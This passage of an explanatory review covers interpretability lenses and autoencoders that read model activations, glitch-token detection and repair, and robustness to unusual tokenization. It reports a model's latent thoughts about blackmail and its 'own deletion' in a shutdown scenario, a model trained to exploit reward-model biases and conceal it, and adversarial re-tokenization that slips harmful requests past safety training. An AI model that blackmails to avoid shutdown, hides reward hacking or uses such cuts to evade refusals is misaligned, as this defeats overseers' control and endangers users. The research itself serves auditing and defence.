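Gurnee and colleagues also tested what happens without the single-token requirement. They wrote 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens did well on one-token concepts but did much worse as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

Their first remedy, the Template Lens, gives whole words their own directions. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its vectors at the last position. They then computed

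$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all the words, $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors vary, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates passages leading up to $w$ from the others.

The Template Lens worked about equally well for words of every length. It listed "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens listed "black", and "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens listed "phot". When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but it answered "German" after the researchers swapped the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven". Like the tuned lens, the Template Lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and a few words came up so often in irrelevant places that the researchers had to filter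 them out. It also replaces one fixed list with another, so it can only find words that someone thought to include.

The second remedy, the Oracle Lens, trains one model to propose phrases and another to turn phrases into template directions. Training rewards the first model when a combination of its phrases reconstructs much of the original vector. In the blackmail scenario, its phrases expressed thoughts that a list of single tokens couldn't. It produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and" at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off, and "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the time stamp of the email that announced the shutdown.

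### Finding "black hole"

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) introduces Concept Lens, an approach that needs less computation and uses the token list as a set of clues. In the paper's main example, Llama-3.1-8B has to complete a sentence by naming the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should identify the object as a black hole before answering. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could begin "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" wouldn't solve the problem, since "hole black" would give the same sum.

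The first step, Propose, produces candidates from tokens in different parts of the ranking, not just the top. It places each token after the original prompt in a sentence that asks what concept the model will think of, and the model completes the sentence. If the first token is "black", one completion is "black hole".

The second step, Score, checks each candidate against the original vector. The model reads a fixed text that asks it to remember the concept "black hole" and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so differences in the model's activations there must come from the concept it is holding in mind. The researchers average these activations after subtracting what is normal at each position:

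$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $C$ is the candidate, $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$ in the sentence about Paris, $\mu_t$ is the usual vector there, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. After converting $v_C$ to the layer under study, they compare it with the original vector $h$. For a given $h$, the score is proportional to

$$\cos\big(\text{norm}(J v_C),\ \text{norm}(J h)\big)$$

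A high score means that both vectors would push the model's output in a similar direction. The same rule applies to single tokens, so words and phrases appear in one ranking. In the example, "black hole" ranked first.

To check the scoring step, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and built a vector from the pieces. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model, this vector was closer to the direction for the original word than to that of any other word in the set. When they used only the first piece or averaged the pieces, the figure was at most 66.8%. As in the studies of detokenization, the researchers needed single-token words so that they had an original direction to compare with each vector they built.

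The main test ran 2,400 prompts like the black hole prompt on five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens and with R-lens, a later variant designed to be more faithful in early layers. They counted a prompt as a success if the target was in the top ten in any of the model's middle layers. The table gives averages over the five models.

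| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in the top ten | Top ten if the target is supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the base lens. The main difficulty is therefore getting the right concept into the candidate list, rather than ranking it. When a target was among a method's own candidates, each of the three methods ranked it in the top ten roughly 85% of the time. Template Lens did worse overall mainly because its list, which Gong and colleagues had expanded to 38,400 entries, contained only about a quarter of the targets.

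When given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 89.9% of the time. Most of the missed targets were therefore probably lost when the method chose which first tokens to try or limited how many completions it kept. Concept Lens can identify a phrase that has no token of its own, but it still needs a single-token clue to find it.

The high completion rate also raises the concern that a candidate may come from the text rather than the activation under study, since the model might guess "black hole" from the prompt and the word "black". The scoring step, which ignores how likely the model was to propose a candidate, is meant to prevent this. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the original vector with one from a paired prompt, the ranking shifted to the paired prompt's concept. Swapping the concepts' directions inside the model also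 put the matching new answer in the top ten and removed the old one in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, compared with 1.4% to 9.8% for Template Lens. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer some of these questions without representing the expected concept at all, so a miss doesn't always mean the lens failed.

Whole phrases can reveal things that a final answer doesn't. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that Noor was the youngest in two puzzles, although the facts in one of them contradicted each other. The top-ranked concept was "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

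### Descriptions in free text

Other methods let a model describe an activation in its own words. One of them, Patchscopes, needs almost no preparation, and Kaplan and colleagues used it to recover whole words. But Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the inserted activation, so a fluent description may reflect those associations rather than what the activation contained.

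*LatentQA* argues that probes which output one number or one token limit which behaviours researchers can capture. It instead trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, but the questions can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question changed the scores by about ten percent. One model, when asked about a reply about electronic locks, made up an explanation about a memorable brand name.

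Their own method, the natural-language autoencoder, asks no question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so they judge it by how well the second model can work backwards from it. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

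$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

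Both Anthropic teams examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Even on an unrelated question such as 17 times 23, the Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens, while the logit lens listed neither. An auditor would still have to guess how the two words were related. The autoencoder's descriptions linked the model's odd behaviour to "known reward model biases", and some named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about them. With these descriptions, an AI agent could find the root cause without seeing any training data. But an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned only specific biases, not the general idea behind them.

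Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

This wider reach brings a risk of invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true.

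Their measurements suggest why training doesn't remove these errors. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Even the wrong Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor identify the topic as Korean history. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, calls the original method's output "mostly confabulated" and attributes this to the reward. The flat error rate makes it less likely that the reward creates the false claims, but rewarding reconstruction isn't enough to eliminate them.

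Reading the prompt lets an auditor check a description's claims about the prompt, but not a claim that the model feels manipulated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways. In one test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of a planned rhyme, turned the edited text back into an activation, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

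The Oracle Lens leaves less room for invention because its reconstructor is fixed during the final stage of training, so the two models can't adapt to each other. The reconstructor also has to rebuild the activation from template directions alone. The Oracle Lens explained only 31% of the variance, on a somewhat different measure.

| Method | What it can name | Preparation for a new model |
|---|---|---|
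| Jacobian lens | Single tokens | One matrix per layer, from up to a thousand short texts |
| Concept Lens | Phrases that start with a token from the list | 0.1 hours on one A100 chip for 52 layers, given an existing lens |
| Template Lens | Words on a prepared list | 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–2,000 for generated text |
| Oracle Lens | Short phrases | An estimated 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer |
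| Natural-language autoencoder | Anything expressible in a few paragraphs | 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips for one layer of Gemma-3-27B |

The autoencoder is also slow, because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for describing every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, which makes it the most practical method for large-scale monitoring, even though it is also the most restricted by the vocabulary.

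### A workspace of words

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions found by their lens play a role in Claude similar to that of the global workspace in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, and that this is the information a person can report and reason with. Only about 25 of the lens's directions are strongly active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

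To test how much the lens directions matter, the researchers built vectors for unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. In 90 two-step questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, worked only 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. So most of the effect came from the small part that the model can readily put into words.

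A further experiment located the start of this workspace without the lens. The researchers blended the vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]". In early layers, the model's activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it switched sharply to one country or the other. The lens also starts to give meaningful lists at about that layer, which suggests that something in the model changes there. However, the experiment used only countries with single-token names.

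The one-token limit is almost certainly a property of the lens. Template directions for longer names redirected the model's answers about as well as those for short ones, so models can evidently reason with "Tchaikovsky" as they do with "spider". Another result suggests that the lens directions are only approximate. Just after the workspace begins, the model's next layers amplified some directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into learned features, more strongly than they amplified the lens's directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the model's real working directions because they don't have to correspond to a token.

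It is harder to say whether the workspace consists of words at all. Gurnee and colleagues offer two readings. Their account may be incomplete, and the workspace may contain more than the Jacobian lens and its extensions can find. Every direction in the lens comes from an effect on words, so the lens would be unlikely to find anything else. Alternatively, words may have a special status in language models. A model can act only by producing tokens, and most of its input is text, so a format close to words would be convenient for passing results between layers.

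They leave open a similar question about why the lens lists mostly noise in the first third of the model. Those layers may hold no workspace content, or they may hold it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't read. The better early-layer results reported for R-lens suggest that at least some of the noise comes from the lens.

Researchers could test the second reading, that words have a special status. If the workspace is verbal because the output is verbal, a language model that can also generate images could develop a visual part in its workspace.

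## Glitch tokens: a failure that comes with its own list of suspects

A fixed vocabulary limits what a lens can output, but it also lets researchers test a model on every entry. They use this to study glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary small enough to test one token at a time.

### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

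*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a forum post from February 2023, describes how Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident. They had sorted token vectors into clusters. To see whether the tokens in a cluster had related meanings, they looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

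When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and with most of the other strings it stopped after the opening quotation mark. An older GPT-3 model responded with evasions such as "I can't hear you", insults, and in one case "You are a banana". Some answers changed from run to run even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and so should give the same answer every time. They guessed that several tokens were almost tied, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

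They then asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT left 374. They judged 133 of these, about 0.26% of the vocabulary, to be "truly weird". The other 241 were "merely confused", often fragments that rarely occur alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

### A vocabulary entry with almost no training

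Developers build the tokenizer first and train the model afterwards, often on different text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are the usernames of people who posted very often in a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per comment. A username that appears this often can become a single token. If the developers filter such threads out of the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely appears in the text the model is trained on.

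Training affects such a token in two ways. On the input side, the model adjusts a token's vector only when the token occurs in the text, so the vector of an absent token stays close to its random starting value. On the output side, every prediction adjusts the vectors of all tokens. If $w_j$ is the output vector of token $j$, the slope of the training loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p_j - y_j)\,h$$

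where $h$ is the final vector in the residual stream, $p_j$ is the probability the model gave to token $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if $j$ really came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, $y_j$ is always 0. Each step therefore moves $w_j$ away from $h$ and makes the token less likely. All absent tokens get pushed in similar directions, which helps explain why they end up close together and why the model struggles to write them. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, so there these pushes also change the vectors that the model reads.

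The measurements mostly fit this account. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a follow-up by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), reports that the vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J lay 0.06 from the average of all token vectors, compared with a typical distance of 1.00. Glitch tokens were also unusually close to the average in GPT-2 small, but in GPT-2 XL they were among the farthest from it. A search for one fixed position will therefore miss them in some models.

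A few glitch tokens had probably received a little training. For a time, ChatGPT repeated " Smartstocks", another username from the counting forum, as "406". It replaced two usernames from that forum with numbers, which would be a strange coincidence if neither had appeared in its training data.

### Four ways to search

Later researchers looked for methods that needed fewer prompts and worked on any open model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, applied theirs to 24 models. They first inspect the tokenizer and set aside special markers, fragments of characters, and tokens that no input text can produce. They then rank the remaining tokens by an indicator computed from the model's weights, such as how short a token's vector is, and prompt the model to repeat the highest-ranked ones. For Llama 2 this gave 639 candidates, about 2% of the vocabulary, and prompting confirmed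 20 of them.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents GlitchHunter, which relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into clusters, and tests 5% of each cluster. It keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens, builds a new graph from them, and repeats until the set stops shrinking. On eight models, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens by the paper's definition, and it found 63.20% of all such tokens. It took 73 minutes on average, while testing every token took 365.

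*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) detects glitch tokens from activity inside the model. In Llama-2-7B-chat, these tokens produced unusual attention patterns and feed-forward activations, most clearly in layers 19 to 31. GlitchProber labels a small sample of tokens by prompting, compresses their activations to a few numbers, and trains a classifier to sort the rest of the vocabulary. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 across five models.

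The most recent of the four, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. The model has to repeat token $t$, and the researchers measure the entropy of its prediction:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid t)\,\log p(v \mid t)$$

Here $p(v \mid t)$ is the probability that the model writes token $v$ when asked to repeat $t$. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 6.9 if it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens. To avoid computing this for the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner moves through it in small steps:

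1. Start from one token, $c$, and find the 32 tokens with the nearest vectors.
2. Estimate the entropy of each neighbour from the slope at $c$, using $\hat{H}(t) \approx H(c) + \nabla H(c)^\top (e_t - e_c)$, where $e_t$ and $e_c$ are the two tokens' vectors.
3. Test the eight neighbours with the highest estimates. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.
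4. Continue from whichever of the eight has the highest measured entropy.

The slope is reliable only over short distances, so the search stays among near neighbours. Wu and colleagues gave three of the methods 2,000 guesses each in ten models and counted the glitch tokens they found.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
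| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's advantage is large in Llama-2 and Mistral but small on average, and in Qwen2.5 the simpler ranking did slightly better. Entropy can also miss cases where a model confidently gives the wrong word, as ChatGPT did with "distribute", because entropy can be low in those cases.

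### How many there are

For Llama 2, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 glitch tokens, Wu and colleagues found at least 532, and Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary. Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of a glitch token. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens the model had hardly trained on, while Zhang and colleagues counted every token the chat model failed to copy exactly after a single prompt.

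Li and colleagues also used a broad definition, counting a token as a glitch token if a model failed any one of three tasks: repeating it, spelling it, or counting its characters. Across seven models with three vocabularies, they found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 entries, or 4.3%. One was "wurden", a common German verb form that Llama-2-13B repeated as "werden".

Two of their results show that this definition covers more than under-trained tokens. First, glitch tokens made up over 2% of the text in three popular instruction and chat datasets, which would be impossible if they were nearly absent from ordinary text. Second, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a tokenizer and training data, yet the overlap between their glitch tokens was only about a third. If missing training text were the main cause, the overlap should be much larger.

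The same problem affects newer figures. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the same three tasks on ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and found that 11.9% to 19.5% of the tokens in each vocabulary failed at least one task. But 15% to 29% of those tokens failed only the character count, which models often get wrong for ordinary words too. The overall failure rates are therefore best read as the share of tokens that a model can't handle perfectly in isolation. The stranger kind of failure does seem to persist. *GlitchPatch* cites user reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though such reports can't show how common it is.

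### Repairing a finished model

A bad token is simplest to remove from the vocabulary before training, because a trained model has adapted to a particular way of splitting text.

Some repairs change the model's internal computation. Zhang and colleagues fixed 50.06% of glitch tokens by pushing the tokens' activations back into the normal range. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small set of extra weights that switch on only when needed, and reports an average repair rate of 86.88%.

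Tang and colleagues change the model's input rather than the model itself. They first tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer would leave the string in smaller pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.8% of glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of normal ones, and total failures rose. Normal tokens broke because they can depend on the same merges. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so without that merge the model receives "Infrastructure" in three pieces and fails the tests.

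Their final method, GlitchPatch, keeps all the merge rules. After the tokenizer has run, it replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. To choose a replacement, it scores each candidate on 12 prompts:

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

$N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of prompts the model originally failed and now passes, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number it originally passed and now fails, $m_+$ is the total number it originally passed, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens added. If the model originally passed 4 of the 12 prompts, a replacement that fixes seven, breaks one and adds two tokens scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.078, just above the required 0.05. The best candidate must also pass separate prompts before GlitchPatch adopts it.

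GlitchPatch repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens unchanged. In the same comparison, GlitchCleaner repaired 70.73% and GlitchProber 24.63%, both well below their own published figures, so repair rates depend heavily on the models and tests. GlitchPatch also raised average accuracy on questions, copying and code completion involving glitch tokens from 45.2% to 67.8%. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, it reduced the share of unsafe responses from 23.4% to 6.1%.

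However, the paper's rule makes GlitchPatch keep the original token if the model fails all 12 prompts, because $m_+$ is then zero. This could exclude some of the most severe cases.

### What a vocabulary reveals about training data

Companies seldom publish their training data, but the vocabularies they publish with open models contain traces of the text used to build them. Rumbelow and Watkins recognised strings that seemed to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit. A long token shows that its string was common in the tokenizer's training text. If the model can't use that token, the string was probably rare in the model's own training text, which hints at what the developers removed.

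Problem vocabulary can also come from too much training on unwanted text. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looks for it in the unembedding matrix (here with one row per token), without running the model. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into separate directions:

$$W = U S V^\top$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in the residual stream. The matching column of $U$ contains every token's score for that direction, and $S$ gives the direction's strength. Miyashita lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of these lists contained words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. These words appeared in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, which suggests that they came from the original training data and that later training did not remove them.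 A related score, applied to GPT-OSS-120B, picked out a Chinese string already known as a glitch token.

The weights don't always show which of the two causes is responsible. In Gemma-2-2B, the most tightly grouped list was of words printed with the long s used before the nineteenth century, such as "itſelf". Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data contains a lot of old print. That may be right, but rare tokens also end up close together, so the grouping could instead mean that the model rarely saw these spellings. The vocabulary supports only the narrower conclusion that such spellings were common when Google built the tokenizer.

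Glitch-token research has also produced practical advice for developers. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing text the same way for the tokenizer and the model, checking for tokens that no input can produce, and looking for under-trained tokens after small test runs. These checks take less work than repairing a finished model.

### Longer strings that nobody can list

Rumbelow and Watkins could find and count glitch tokens because each token has its own vector and its own place on a finite list. A string of several tokens has neither, so if some rare phrase made GPT-3 behave just as oddly, they could not have found it by clustering token vectors or scanning the vocabulary.

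The number of strings grows too fast with length for a full search. Li and colleagues tested every token in GPT-2 small in about six hours. At that rate, testing all 2.5 billion pairs of tokens would take around 34 years, and testing all sequences of three would take 1.7 million years. A company with thousands of machines could test the pairs, at least in a model this small, but most would be strings no user would ever type.

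Rumbelow and Watkins did compare glitch tokens with 100 random strings of letters and digits, which typically span several tokens.

| Repeated correctly | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 glitch tokens | 21% | 51% | 20% |
| 100 nonsense strings | 89% | 94% | 100% |

So unfamiliar text alone doesn't usually cause the failure, which supports the untrained-vector explanation. But a sample of 100 is far too small to rule out rare cases. If multi-token strings were "truly weird" as often as single tokens (0.26%), the sample would probably contain none.

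Some evidence suggests that combinations of tokens can fail even when each token works on its own. GlitchPatch builds its replacements only from tokens that pass all three tests individually, yet it also has to estimate how often adjacent pairs fail. When Tang and colleagues left out that estimate, the repair rate in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 81.73%. However, these replacements split existing strings in unusual ways, and the failures include ordinary mistakes in spelling and counting.

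Tang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jang and colleagues, *Improbable bigrams expose vulnerabilities of incomplete tokens in byte-level tokenizers*, about pairs of tokens that each contain only part of a character's bytes and would rarely appear side by side. Such a pair is close to a multi-token glitch. Jang and colleagues could search for these pairs systematically because they could again get a list from the tokenizer, this time of incomplete tokens.

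Researchers do search for longer strings when they want a particular output. Wu and colleagues adapted their method from earlier ones that use gradients to find text that triggers a chosen response, including suffixes that get a model to answer harmful requests. Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a search of this kind when they came across " SolidGoldMagikarp". Researchers can use such searches to prove that a dangerous string exists, but not to measure the failure rate across all strings or show that a repair has fixed most of the dangerous ones, both of which they can do for the tokens in a vocabulary.

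## The same text cut differently

In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model mistook the glitch token "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a fort-building game. It answered correctly once GlitchPatch had split the string differently. This works because there are usually many ways to split the same text into tokens from a model's vocabulary.

A four-letter word has three gaps between its letters, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to cut the word. "Poor" could be one token, two tokens such as "po" and "or", or four single letters. A string of $n$ letters can be cut in up to $2^{n-1}$ ways, which for 40 letters is about 550 billion. Some of these are impossible because the vocabulary lacks the pieces, but the number still grows exponentially with length. The tokenizer always cuts a given string the same way, which is called the canonical tokenization.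 Developers train models on canonically tokenized text, and researchers use it in nearly all tests.

### How well models cope with unusual cuts

Studies of detokenization split single words artificially, but *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recut whole prompts and ran 20 benchmarks on three instruction-tuned models. It used either a random cut finer than the canonical one or one token per character. The second and third columns below give the average share of its normal performance that each model kept. The last column gives accuracy on the harder version of the ARC science questions.

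| Model | Random cut | One token per character | ARC, canonical → per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 86.4% → 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% → 53.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 77.0% → 32.4% |

The averages somewhat overstate the models' performance, because a model that guesses on four-option questions still gets about 25% right. OLMo-2 kept 42% of its ARC accuracy but scored only about seven points above guessing. Qwen's results are still impressive, since its training text contained almost nothing like these prompts.

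All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote a free answer than when they picked from multiple-choice options. They wrote in canonical tokens even when the prompt was not split that way, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this familiar text helps them as the answer grows.

For some tasks, an unusual cut is better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues built four such tasks for Llama-3.1-8B:

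| Task | Cut | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell an acronym | Characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of some code | Characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

In the last row, 1000000 becomes "1", "000" and "000" instead of Llama-3's usual "100", "000" and "0". The model's arithmetic score nearly doubled without further training, so a test that used only the canonical cut would have underestimated what the model could do. But finer cuts don't help with every spelling task. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and word manipulation, the same model fell from 68.0% to 52.7% when the text was split into single characters.

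Some of this tolerance comes from pretraining. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) found that models partly learn to treat different cuts of the same text alike, although they train only on canonical ones. According to *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), a model that receives single characters first rebuilds the words internally.

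Pretraining alone doesn't produce sensible answers, though. When Zheng and colleagues gave a base model (one without instruction tuning) a recipe request split into single characters, its answer began "I aam glade tio hear". They suspected that models can interpret oddly cut words but treat them as misspellings. Both the base and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B could repeat an oddly cut word over 90% of the time. But when asked whether an oddly cut word or one with a real spelling mistake was misspelled, they scored near chance (48.2% and 55.8%).

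A base model continues text in the style it is given, so it copies the apparent mistakes. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently however the request is written, but this depends on the markers that separate the request from the answer. When Zheng and colleagues left the markers out of the tuning data, the model wrote nonsense again.

### Why safety training can miss an unusual cut

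A model that understands a request under many cuts may still fail to refuse it under some of them. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) showed that harmful requests can get past the safety training of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 when the text is identical and only the cut changes. Unusual cuts also made the separate classifiers that developers use to screen requests less effective.

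Geh and colleagues explain this by a difference in scale. Pretraining uses vast amounts of text and spreads the meaning of a word over many possible cuts. Later safety training uses far less data, all of it cut the canonical way, so the model may learn to refuse only near the canonical cut. They conclude that a full solution might require safety training during pretraining.

The most detailed study of the problem, *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026), begins by measuring how much a single split matters. The researchers split one token at a time in 20 harmless sentences, at 526 places in all, and tested the base version of OLMo-2-7B. The median split made the expected continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence made the continuation about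 56 times less likely, so an average over random splits can hide a few very damaging ones. When the researchers added up to 20 splits, the effect depended more on the sentence than on which of its tokens they split.

They then looked at what happens inside the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B when it reads a harmful request. They trained two probes on canonical prompts, using the residual stream at the last token before the answer. One probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the signal that refusal depends on. The other identifies which of six topics a harmful request is about. Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%.

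| Cut of the harmful request | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same number of added tokens | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen to defeat safety training | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random cuts weaken both signals. The adversarial cuts weaken the refusal signal much further but weaken the topic signal no more than random cuts do, so the model still represents what the request is about. Both probes were trained on canonical prompts, so a low score shows only that the signal is missing from its usual direction. The model could still represent the harm in some other way.

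A second experiment suggests that the model's refusal mechanism still works. Wolf and colleagues took 80 attacked prompts that had produced unsafe answers and added the usual refusal direction to the model's activations. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and unsafe answers fell to 5.0%. With a random direction of the same size, 92.5% of the answers remained unsafe. The attack apparently keeps the refusal signal from appearing, rather than damaging the processing that follows it. Adding the direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so it isn't a usable defence.

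### Consistency training

If a model already refuses the canonical version of a request, it can serve as its own teacher. In the consistency training that Wolf and colleagues propose, a frozen copy of the model reads the canonical prompt, while the copy in training, the student, reads the same prompt under another cut. Training penalises the student for any difference between the two. When the comparison uses the models' outputs, the penalty is

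$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t_i, y_{<j})\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $t_c$ is the canonical prompt, $t_i$ is another cut of it, and $y_{<j}$ is the part of the frozen model's answer before position $j$. Other versions compare the residual streams, either at the last prompt token alone or along the answer as well.

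For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight cuts, which averaged 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical one. They trained on the two cuts with the largest penalty, plus the canonical prompt to preserve normal behaviour. The method needs no labels or model answers written by people.

The researchers recut only the prompt and left the answer canonical, and they prove that this doesn't change the best result training can reach. Let $Z$ be the prompt's text, $t^Z$ a random cut of it, $X$ the continuation, $\mu$ the true probabilities of continuations, and $P$ the model's probabilities. The average loss is

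$$H(X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\mu(\cdot \mid Z) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid t^Z))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(t_c(X) \mid X, t^Z)\big]$$

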